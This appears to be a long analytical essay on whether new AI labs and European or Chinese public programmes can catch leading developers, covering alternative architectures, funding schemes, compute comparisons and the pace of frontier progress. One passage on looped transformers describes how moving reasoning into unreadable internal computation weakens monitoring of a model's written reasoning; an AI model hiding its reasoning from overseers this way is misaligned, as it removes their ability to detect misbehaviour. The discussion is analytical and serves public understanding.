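Hybrids have the best record in fair comparisons. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained several models with 8 billion weights on the same 3.5 trillion fragments of text. The pure state-space model did worse than the transformer on tasks that required copying from the prompt, but the hybrid beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tests. In October 2025 Moonshot published Kimi Linear, which replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with a related mechanism. It beat a full-attention model trained in the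 same way on the same text, and generated output up to six times as fast when the text was very long. But it was only about 1.16 times as compute-efficient in training, far short of the tenfold improvement that SPRIND asked for.

MiniMax's main model of January 2025, with 456 billion weights, used a fast substitute for attention in seven of every eight layers. The company went back to full attention for M2 that October because its researchers had found that such hybrids were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale, a problem that had not appeared in their small tests.

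Companies using this family of designs mostly sell speed and low running costs. Liquid AI, which grew out of MIT, raised $250 million in December 2024 and makes small models for phones and laptops. Cartesia, which Gu helped found, makes speech systems that have to respond immediately. Such companies argue that transformers cost too much to run on long or continuous input. Leading models can process about a million fragments of text at a time, so the objection is more to their cost than to their abilities.

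### Agents that learn from their own experience

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, is trying to build AI without using any human text. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest first funding round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Its backers include the British government's fund, Sovereign AI (Sovereign AI, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Huang and Lin, describes the planned system as an agent that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation.

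The leaders also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a model already trained on much of what people have written. This pretraining matters because an agent learns only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and it gets no reward to learn from until it does. A pretrained model that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 90 attempts.

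Go and chess avoid this problem because a beginner program can play a copy of itself, and one side usually wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way. Few useful tasks have such an opponent. Even AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that three of Ineffable's new "cofounders" worked on with Silver, started by imitating recorded human games.

Silver's case still rests mainly on his team's record in games. More recently, a smaller company, Induction Labs, let a model explore a terminal, the text window through which programmers give a computer commands, and choose for itself what to try. The model reached up to five times as many different situations as one following a fixed strategy. Induction Labs then trained a model to predict how a terminal responds, using only this experience in that stage of training. International Business Times UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the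 Model Choose What to Explore* reports that the trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of such predictions. Simulating a terminal is a narrow skill, and the result does not show that an agent could start from nothing.

Language models solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the claim that they only compress and recombine human knowledge and can't discover anything can no longer be defended. Radical Ventures attributes that claim to supporters of this route. The models that solved the problems had learned partly by reinforcement learning, which supports the half of Silver's argument that learning from one's own attempts leads beyond what people have written. But the results give no reason to start without human text.

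Other new laboratories are trying to build models that keep learning after release, since the weights of today's models stay fixed once training ends. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million in February 2026 to build systems that adapt to each task without changing the weights. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, founded Core Automation with a similar interest. Genewein's list shows that the critics and the leaders largely agree on this problem.

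### How the four routes compare with transformers

None of the four routes has publicly matched the best transformers in general ability. On a broad set of language tests, only the hybrids have matched a transformer trained with equal compute, and they keep part of the transformer architecture.

| Route | Comparison at equal compute | Where it does well |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | None on general tasks | Planning robot movements |
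| Diffusion | About 16 times less efficient by loss | Fast writing, and possibly training on scarce text |
| State-space hybrids | Slightly better at 8 billion weights (Nvidia) and 48 billion (Moonshot) | Long texts and cheap running |
| Learning from experience alone | None on general tasks | Games and other simulated worlds |

By the usual estimate, each model in Nvidia's comparison took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of Grok 4's compute. Given MiniMax's experience, Nvidia's result may not hold at the frontier.

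The empty cells for JEPA and experience partly reflect what those systems are for. RoboJEPA, for example, can't be compared with GPT-5.5 on a law exam. If RoboJEPA's successors became the standard way to control robots, AMI Labs or Meta could earn a great deal without catching up in general capability. They would catch up with frontier developers overall only if physical understanding also improved reasoning about other things, as LeCun expects, or if robotics became a large part of what people mean by frontier AI.

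### How quickly large companies take up new ideas

If one of these routes began to succeed, the entrant using it would keep its advantage only until the leaders adopted the method. Recent cases suggest adoption can take from a few weeks to nearly two years.

| Idea | Earlier example | Taken up by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Google, December 2024 | 3 months |
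| Diffusion for text | Inception's Mercury, February 2025 | Google, May 2025 | 3 months |
| State-space layers and relatives | Mamba, December 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 21 months |
| Looped transformers | Huginn, February 2025 | OpenAI's Astra, by September 2026 | About 19 months |
| Models that only make decisions | TypeSafe's Jev, September 2026 | Microsoft, October 2026 | About 3 weeks |

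Reasoning models are the clearest case of a major change spreading fast. After OpenAI showed with o1 that the approach worked, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models within about five months. But OpenAI was already a leader and o1 built on standard methods, so its rivals had most of what they needed to build their own.

Jev is a much smaller invention. TypeSafe AI, founded by a former OpenAI researcher and two others, built it for programs that need a decision rather than text. A developer asks it to choose from a list, give a score, or estimate the probability of a yes, and it returns an answer that software can use directly. Kumari (2026) notes in *What is Jev?* that the company expects it to work alongside large language models, not replace them. About three weeks later, Smith reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) that Microsoft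 was selling Microsoft-Decision-1 for the same kinds of work.

Microsoft had probably started earlier or adapted a model it already had, because three weeks is too short to study Jev and build a new kind of model from scratch. Either way, TypeSafe had the market to itself for less than a month. Google's diffusion model probably also came from parallel work, since its researchers had used diffusion for images for years.

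OpenAI's case is more revealing because it involves a flagship model. In September 2026 Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI had used the looped transformer technique in part of Astra, which led Epoch AI's index at the time. A looped transformer sends its input through the same block of layers several times, so a model with 1 billion weights that loops four times does about as much arithmetic per word as an ordinary one with 4 billion. The idea dates from 2018. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes Huginn, a published model with 3.5 billion weights that got better at reasoning when it looped up to 50 times, but answered more slowly and used more memory.

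The public evidence for looping was mixed. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that used the same training compute, not just one with the same number of weights, and that the ordinary model may then perform better. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites one study in which looped models reasoned about as well as ordinary ones of equal depth but remembered facts much worse. It also cites two others that reached opposite conclusions under different rules. OpenAI had enough compute to settle the question itself at a size few outsiders could afford.

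Leading developers can adopt an idea without relying on it. Gemini Diffusion was a demonstration, and OpenAI limited its use of looping.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker made the best-known argument for why leaders might still be slow to adopt a different approach. In a 2020 paper, *The Hardware Lottery*, which is widely cited (Kahn 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*), she argued that ideas in AI often succeed because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. Neural networks needed cheap graphics chips before AlexNet could win the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The transformer did well partly because it processes all the words of a training text at once, which keeps those chips busy.

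A method that runs inefficiently on existing chips can cost more to train even if it needs less arithmetic. If it takes half as many operations but the chips run at a quarter of their usual speed, training costs twice as much. The leaders have also tuned their software and data centres to transformers, and their customers have built products around how current models behave. A new design would make some of that work worthless, much as the centrifuge made diffusion plants obsolete.

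Leaders may also stay with methods they trust because, as Epoch AI notes, a failed run costs them far more than it costs a small laboratory. Safety concerns can also slow them. Developers watch for misbehaviour by reading the steps a reasoning model writes out, but looping moves some of those steps into numbers that nobody can read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI replied that it had restricted the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. A less careful entrant could use looping more extensively.

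I think hardware protects entrants less than it seems to, because nearly all of them rent the same chips as the leaders. Mamba's inventors wrote special code to make it run fast on Nvidia's processors, and that code works equally well for Google or OpenAI. Ineffable uses Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, as Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), so it is a customer of DeepMind's parent company. Nvidia has also agreed to design infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning with Ineffable. That could remove an obstacle for Silver's method, but Nvidia would have good reason to sell the result to others.

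The hardware lottery would help an entrant more if its method needed hardware that the leaders didn't own. But the entrant would then have to keep special machines ahead of mass-produced ones, the problem that ruined the Fifth Generation project.

### How much an entrant can keep secret

An entrant can delay the leaders by hiding its findings. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who runs AMI Labs' work on world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans. The source is ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. It adds that even a company supplying data to such laboratories knows little about how they use it.

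However, AMI Labs can't keep its basic method secret. LeCun published JEPA in 2022, his theorem is public, and Meta has released the code and all the trained models from RoboJEPA. AMI Labs also plans to publish its own code to attract outside researchers. It can still withhold its data, its failed experiments and the details that make training work at scale. For a method that depends on robot or factory recordings, these may be worth more than the architecture. A leader that wanted to adopt the method would have to collect similar recordings, which could take longer than changing the layers of a language model.

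Staff are harder to contain. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new laboratories who came from DeepMind, and their former colleagues there know a good deal about what the founders were working on when they left. People can also move back. In Radical Ventures' middle scenario for these companies, between success and failure, a larger company absorbs their staff and inventions, as Google did with Hinton's start-up within months of AlexNet's win.

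## What can public funding and coordination add?

Private investors already back new AI methods with billions of dollars, so public money adds most when it funds work they would not. European governments have tried this in several ways in 2026. Germany's innovation agency funds small teams with untried methods, seven countries plan a shared laboratory for research beyond language models, and the European Union offers computing power to developers who use the same approach as the leaders. China funds both new methods and large language models.

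### Ten small bets on new methods

SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) describes a competition with three rounds over 24 months and fewer teams in each round. Each of the ten teams gets up to €3 million in the first round, up to six get €8 million more in the second, and up to three get another €15.5 million in the third. The total is at most €124.5 million, whereas funding all ten teams through every round would cost up to €265 million.

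Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, made the classic case for this design in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Engineers' first estimates of a design's cost and performance are usually poor, but they improve once work begins. If the early stages are cheap, a sponsor can start several designs at once and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages. The Manhattan Project did roughly this, backing several methods of making bomb material at once, so it could drop the centrifuge when Beams got stuck. Japan's Fifth Generation project, by contrast, committed to logic programming from the start.

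If five routes each have a 10% chance of success, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9⁵). Each extra route adds less than the one before. The second adds 9 percentage points and the tenth about 4.

Failures in AI are unlikely to be independent, though. All the teams could fail because methods that do well in small tests lose their advantage in large runs, or because bigger transformers can do everything the new designs were meant to do. Suppose every route depends on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each route independently has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls from 41% to 34%. In the last column below, the assumption has only a 20% chance of being true,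 and each route has a 50% chance of success if it is.

| Number of routes | Independent | Shared assumption, 50% likely | Shared assumption, 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 20% |

Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, says three bets on the scale of AMI Labs are not enough and Europe needs thirty. If each bet had an independent 10% chance of success, thirty would give about a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all depend on the same assumption, and that assumption is probably false, going from ten bets to thirty would barely raise the chance of success.

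A sponsor should therefore care more about how different its teams are than how many it has. Some of SPRIND's teams are building either world models for robots or systems that keep learning, which AMI Labs and Adaption Labs are also attempting with far more money. If those companies fail because of a basic flaw in their approaches, the SPRIND teams probably will too. Other teams probably add more variety. They work on live measurements from machines, algorithms that invent industrial hardware, or a model trained on the weights of other networks.

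The first round also has to produce useful evidence. If the jury chose at random, the most promising team would reach the last round only three times in ten. Small tests are especially misleading for a method whose benefit grows with compute. In the earlier invented example, the new method did worse than the old one in every run costing less than $1.6 million. A first-round team has €3 million for everything, including salaries. A jury that looked only at final scores would drop a team using the new method, but it might keep the team if it also looked at how quickly results improved from the smallest runs to the largest.

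The tenfold improvement that SPRIND asked for also may not bring a team close to the frontier. A model that needs a tenth of the data would qualify, but the team would save little if chips were its main cost.

### When the winner cannot pay for scaling

A team that wins all three rounds will have received €26.5 million. A well-run Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Even if the team spent all its money renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could afford only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. In the invented example, the new method was nearly four times as efficient as the old one in a training run of that size, and reached the tenfold advantage only in a run more than ten times as large.

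SPRIND expects this problem. When the competition ends in autumn 2028, it will help each of the three winners look for up to €1 billion from public and private investors, but it has not promised the money itself. If a method that works has a one-in-four chance of attracting enough money, a 41% chance of technical success becomes a 10% chance of success at scale.

The European Commission is preparing the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, another possible source of funding. It could invest in companies working on AI, chips or space communications, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

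Even a winner that raises the money it needs may not stay independent. Aleph Alpha was Germany's best-known AI company until Cohere, a Canadian company, bought it in April 2026. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* points out that investors still have reasons to sell even when a government wants European ownership. Otterbach wants the new laboratories to be majority European-owned, but SPRIND takes no shares in return for its grants, so it could not vote on a sale as a shareholder.

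The teams started work only in July 2026, so it is too early to learn much from their results. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, the competition's page, still lists two of the ten teams anonymously.

### A shared laboratory for research beyond language models

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). According to Libnanews, it targets research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from commercial use for many investors. The planned topics include models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for faster scientific research.

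The countries plan to form a consortium that pools time on public computers and owns a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Its management will have much more control than SPRIND's jury has. It could move thousands of chips to a promising project within days, but if it misjudged a method, there might be no second team working on it, as happened with the American centrifuge. Nelson would advise running competing projects inside the laboratory.

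The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, though not all of this is cash. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. They include AMD, the American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Nobody has published how much the laboratory will receive in cash.

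The governments are studying whether to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contribution would equal about 11,400 processors running without pause. At the H100's speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the yearly total is

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is 29% of Grok 4's training compute. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs now use about ten times as much, and the initiative's annual supply would cover about 3% of one. At $2 an hour, the computing time is worth $200 million a year, or 0.4% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026.

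If spent on research, the same amount would pay for about 1,500 training runs the size of the largest RoboJEPA model's, or for 144 projects of 10²⁴ FLOP each. None of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP for its published experiments. So the laboratory could test many new methods thoroughly but could not train a frontier model with any of them.

The usefulness of the computing hours will also depend on where the processors are. Training one large model requires thousands of processors with fast connections between them, and the same number spread across seven countries would suit only smaller experiments. The founders have not said which sites will supply the hours.

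They also want both open science and new companies, and have not yet decided how to license the results. The choice affects whether the laboratory can help anyone catch up. The Human Genome Project's nightly releases helped Celera as much as public researchers, and OpenAI and Google could likewise try any training method the new laboratory published, at a scale it could not afford. Keeping results private for a year would give a European start-up some time, but would disadvantage the universities that had helped pay for the work.

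The organisers plan to start operations and name further contributors in the second quarter of 2027. Eska's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists Piotr Sankowski, who directs a Polish AI research institute, among the advisers who will help choose the laboratory's management and first projects.

### Public computing power for the leaders' recipe

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) invited proposals for a European model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and suggested a mixture-of-experts design, like DeepSeek's. The prize was up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the network of European public supercomputers, for one year. In June, the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA plans an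 open model of about 500 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*), which makes it a same-route follower.

The prize is smaller than it sounds. Suppose all of EuroHPC's machines together equal 50,000 H100s, a rough guess based on the size of JUPITER, its flagship in Germany. The prize would be the equivalent of 1,250 H100s for a year, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Domyn already had 5,760 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. Each is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Domyn's own cluster may offer ten times as much compute as the prize. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August to expand its supercomputer. About 90% of it was debt, which Domyn will have to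 repay whether or not its model succeeds.

Even so, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a respectable model, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. But EUROPA's model, which is already in training, is not due until June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026). If it only matched Kimi K2.5, it would be about 22 months behind the frontier, because OpenAI passed that level with GPT-5 in August 2025. It should do better, since published methods have improved in the meantime.

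So far Domyn has released a small model, Domyn Edge, which came out in October 2026. It has 4 billion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. Its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate (6 × 4 billion weights × 13 trillion tokens), roughly 1/1,600 of Grok 4's. An earlier public project, OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, has trained a model with 9 billion weights and worked on one with 32 billion, using supercomputers in several countries.

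A European company outside the challenge has already released a model larger than the challenge requires. Multiverse Computing (2026) released Quasar, which has 438 billion weights, in September. Quasar scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 30 for a recent model from France's Mistral. Quasar scored 69.3 on a test of programming tasks in a terminal, where Claude Opus 5 led with 89.1.

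In *Sovereign Compute*, aicentral criticises the Commission for choosing a single winner, because this leaves no fallback if EUROPA fails. Nelson's argument applies less to the Commission's choice than to SPRIND, since the leaders' method is already known to work. Splitting the prize among five consortia would have given each about 250 chips. Mistral and Multiverse also provide a partial fallback that the Commission did not have to arrange.

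The AI gigafactories are a much larger plan. Companies would build and run these data centres, and governments would promise to buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU opened bidding for up to seven of them in July (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Official slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl, give smaller minimums for the first phase, equivalent to 25,000 and 40,000 H100s.

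The table compares these plans using the same chip speed as before. OpenAI's row converts its whole $50 billion budget, including the part spent on serving users, into compute at $2 an hour. The row therefore shows the scale of the difference, not the compute available for training.

| Source of compute | Equivalent in H100s | FLOP in a year | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's public prize (rough guess) | 1,250 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.03 |
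| European Future AI Initiative (under study) | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |
| Domyn's own cluster before expansion | 13,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |
| One large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| All seven gigafactories at full size | 600,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 15 |
| OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 | 2.9 million | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 72 |

The gigafactories are the only public plan in the table big enough for frontier training, and the least certain. The EU and national governments want to provide up to €10 billion and attract at least €20 billion from companies. By comparison, major American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, and the rest depends on the budget that starts in 2028. Most of the aid comes in the second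 phase, when a medium-sized site can receive up to €400 million from the EU, compared with up to €100 million in the first, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

Possible bidders doubt that the sites would find enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports their view that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The tender would have each site split its capacity equally between training and running models, but industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. The promised public share of 34% also covers only the chips, not buildings, staff or electricity. Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics too, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, though several other telecoms companies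 have joined bids.

EuroHPC has moved the deadline for the large sites from 12 November to 30 December. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the extension is meant to give bidders more time to prepare. The governments expect to choose winners in early 2027. The sites would then have 18 months to start operating, so most would open in the second half of 2028.

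### China funds both kinds of route

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025), a study by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described China's approach using government announcements and leading Chinese scientists' statements and research. It argued that Western companies had concentrated so heavily on language models that they would be badly placed if those models did not lead to general intelligence. The Chinese state supported language models too, but it also funded alternatives, including designs inspired by the brain.

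Their second study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (May 2025), looked at one city's plan for embodied AI, meaning systems that learn by acting in the real world. Wuhan wanted to use these systems in industry, commerce and scientific research, where the data they collected would make them more capable. It also wanted them to help the state supervise social life. A European laboratory would face justified obstacles to collecting similar data.

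Song-Chun Zhu is the best-known Chinese advocate of a different technical approach. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He describes the dominant approach as big data for small tasks and wants the opposite, a system that handles many tasks after seeing very little data. He contrasts a parrot, which repeats what it has often heard, with a crow, which can work out from a few observations that passing cars will crack nuts for it, and does so because it wants to eat. Zhu thinks general intelligence needs the crow's grasp of cause and effect, as well as its own goals, and that more text will not provide either.

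In January 2024 his institute presented TongTong, a simulated child that lives in a virtual home and chooses its own tasks. The institute compared TongTong's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. This is hard to compare with a language model's results, because three-year-olds don't take the tests used for language models.

In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation published SpikingBrain, a pair of brain-inspired language models whose units stay inactive until their input is strong enough, somewhat like nerve cells. The larger model has 76 billion weights. Given texts of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), the smaller one began answering in less than a hundredth of the time an ordinary transformer took. The researchers trained both models on Chinese-made chips, but they started by converting one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a transformer trained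 in the usual way. SpikingBrain is therefore a more efficient way to run what a transformer has learned, and so far it gives little evidence that a brain-inspired model could reach the frontier without starting from a transformer.

China's strongest models have come from companies that use the same approach as the leading developers, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Language models have continued to improve, so the failure that Hannas and colleagues warned about has not happened. The alternatives were not a waste, because they were partly a precaution against such a failure and the robotics work may prove useful separately. In March 2025 the Chinese government named embodied AI among the industries of the future in its annual work report. But neither TongTong nor SpikingBrain has shown that state support for a different approach can close the gap in general ability.

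### Copy, buy more chips or stop competing

In most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese followers were four to eight months behind the leaders. Costard's argument for the SPRIND competition, that a laboratory copying the leaders ends up five years behind, therefore overstates the lag. Some of these followers had started with budgets that Europe could match. Z.ai, for example, spent $216 million on research and development compute in 2024, close to what it would cost to rent the European initiative's GPU-hours for a year.

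His case is stronger if Europe wants to lead. Copying also depends heavily on distillation, which American companies and politicians are trying to stop. A laboratory that answers to seven governments could hardly train on a competitor's outputs without permission.

Others think Europe's first need is more capital and computing power. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, told the Financial Times that Europe has the technical means to succeed and is held back only by too little investment. He compares a country that builds applications on foreign models to a factory owner whose supplier can cut off the electricity. Research on scaling supports part of the case for investment, since Mertens and colleagues found that compute contributed most to progress at the frontier. More compute also hedges against a change in technical approach, because the same chips can train a transformer or most of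 its proposed replacements.

The difficulty is the amount of money needed. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimates that technological sovereignty needs at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That is less than the American companies' data-centre spending this year alone, and it would have to cover more than AI. Chips also lose value quickly, so a government that buys them before it has a team able to use them may waste much of the money. Sharka may be right, but he sells computing power and models and would benefit from the policy he recommends.

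The Dutch government has mostly declined to compete for computing power. It refused to fund a gigafactory, saying that it had no money for one and that the market should carry the risk, according to IO+'s *Netherlands says no to AI gigafactory, and that's a problem* (2026). Its strategy, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), accepts that the country can't lead in every part of AI. It aims for enough knowledge and capacity to keep access to important technology, and concentrates on fields such as health care, energy and food. Yet a month later the Netherlands helped launch the European Future AI Initiative. A small country can reasonably refuse to fund a gigafactory and still join such an initiative, since a share in a research laboratory costs far less than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

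Stopping altogether is riskier if foreign companies or governments can withdraw their models. Clubic reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were temporarily unavailable to foreign nationals in 2026. A model a year behind the best would still help a hospital or ministry that had lost access to a better one. Providing this backup is a stronger argument for EUROPA than the Commission's hope of matching the best models, and a government that wants a backup should judge the model by whether European organisations can run it reliably.

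The separate programmes would do more to help late entrants catch up by a different route if they worked together. SPRIND will have up to three winners in autumn 2028, and each will need far more compute than it can afford. The first gigafactories should open at about the same time, with governments as their main committed customers. In its first phase, a large site would provide about 350 million H100-hours a year, worth $700 million at $2 an hour. Governments could offer their share of those hours to a winner whose results kept improving with scale. This would cover much of the €1 billion the winner would otherwise have to raise, and give the gigafactory a customer that wanted to train models.

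## Do a moving goal and AI-driven research put the leaders out of reach?

When Celera set out to sequence the human genome in 1998, it had a fixed goal. The rival consortium could speed up its own sequencing, but it couldn't change how much Celera had to sequence. AI development has no fixed endpoint. SPRIND's winners will complete their competition in autumn 2028, when the models they set out to match in July 2026 will be more than two years old.

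A moving goal is harder for a team developing a new method than for one copying an existing model, because the new method takes years to mature. A follower that takes six months to reproduce a model is then six months behind the leaders. A team that needs three years has to aim at whatever the leaders will have by then, and it can't test itself against that today. Centrifuge builders could take decades because a unit of enrichment stayed the same throughout, but the Fifth Generation engineers were competing with ordinary processors that kept improving.

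### How fast the frontier moves

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, and that it is up to 27 hours for the best public models.

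Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long as those the leaders can handle. If the trend lasted, an entrant that took two years to reach today's frontier would still be limited to tasks a hundredth as long as the leaders'. The leaders' models would by then complete tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

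Two years is a long way to extend such a curve, and the curve may already overstate what the models can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also gave models research tasks that require judgment, including designing new tests for AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies, where the tasks that models complete are far shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the goal is still moving, but an entrant has more time than METR's figure implies.

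OpenAI has published a different measure, its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical p of e^−0.99, or 37%. The loss was 0.91 (a typical p of 40%) for GPT-4 and about 0.76 (47%) for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026.

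*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) calculates from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Part of the contrast may come from how the loss was measured. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how it splits text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026, which came much later.

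### What a plateau would change

If the leaders' method stopped improving, an entrant would have a fixed goal again. For example, an entrant at 50 points that gains 15 a year needs ten years to catch a leader at 100 that gains 10 a year. If the leader instead gets stuck at 120 after two years, the entrant needs less than five years in total, even though its own rate of progress is the same.

An entrant that judged OpenAI's progress by pretraining loss could easily underestimate it. Apart from GPT-4.5, a much larger model, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, but its models still became more capable. In a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same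 loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on the index.

Pretraining stalled for nearly three years from 2023, but the frontier kept advancing because of reinforcement learning. Then pretraining began to improve again. A late entrant needs both to stall for long enough to catch up, and the 2026 figures show no sign of that. Pachocki does note that the loss must have a floor above zero, since nobody can predict code perfectly, and that OpenAI doesn't know where it is. He expects smaller reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so frontier models might keep improving even if the loss curve flattens.

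### How much of the research AI already does

AI may also be speeding up the leaders' own progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's November report. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

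METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Outsiders can't check that number because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

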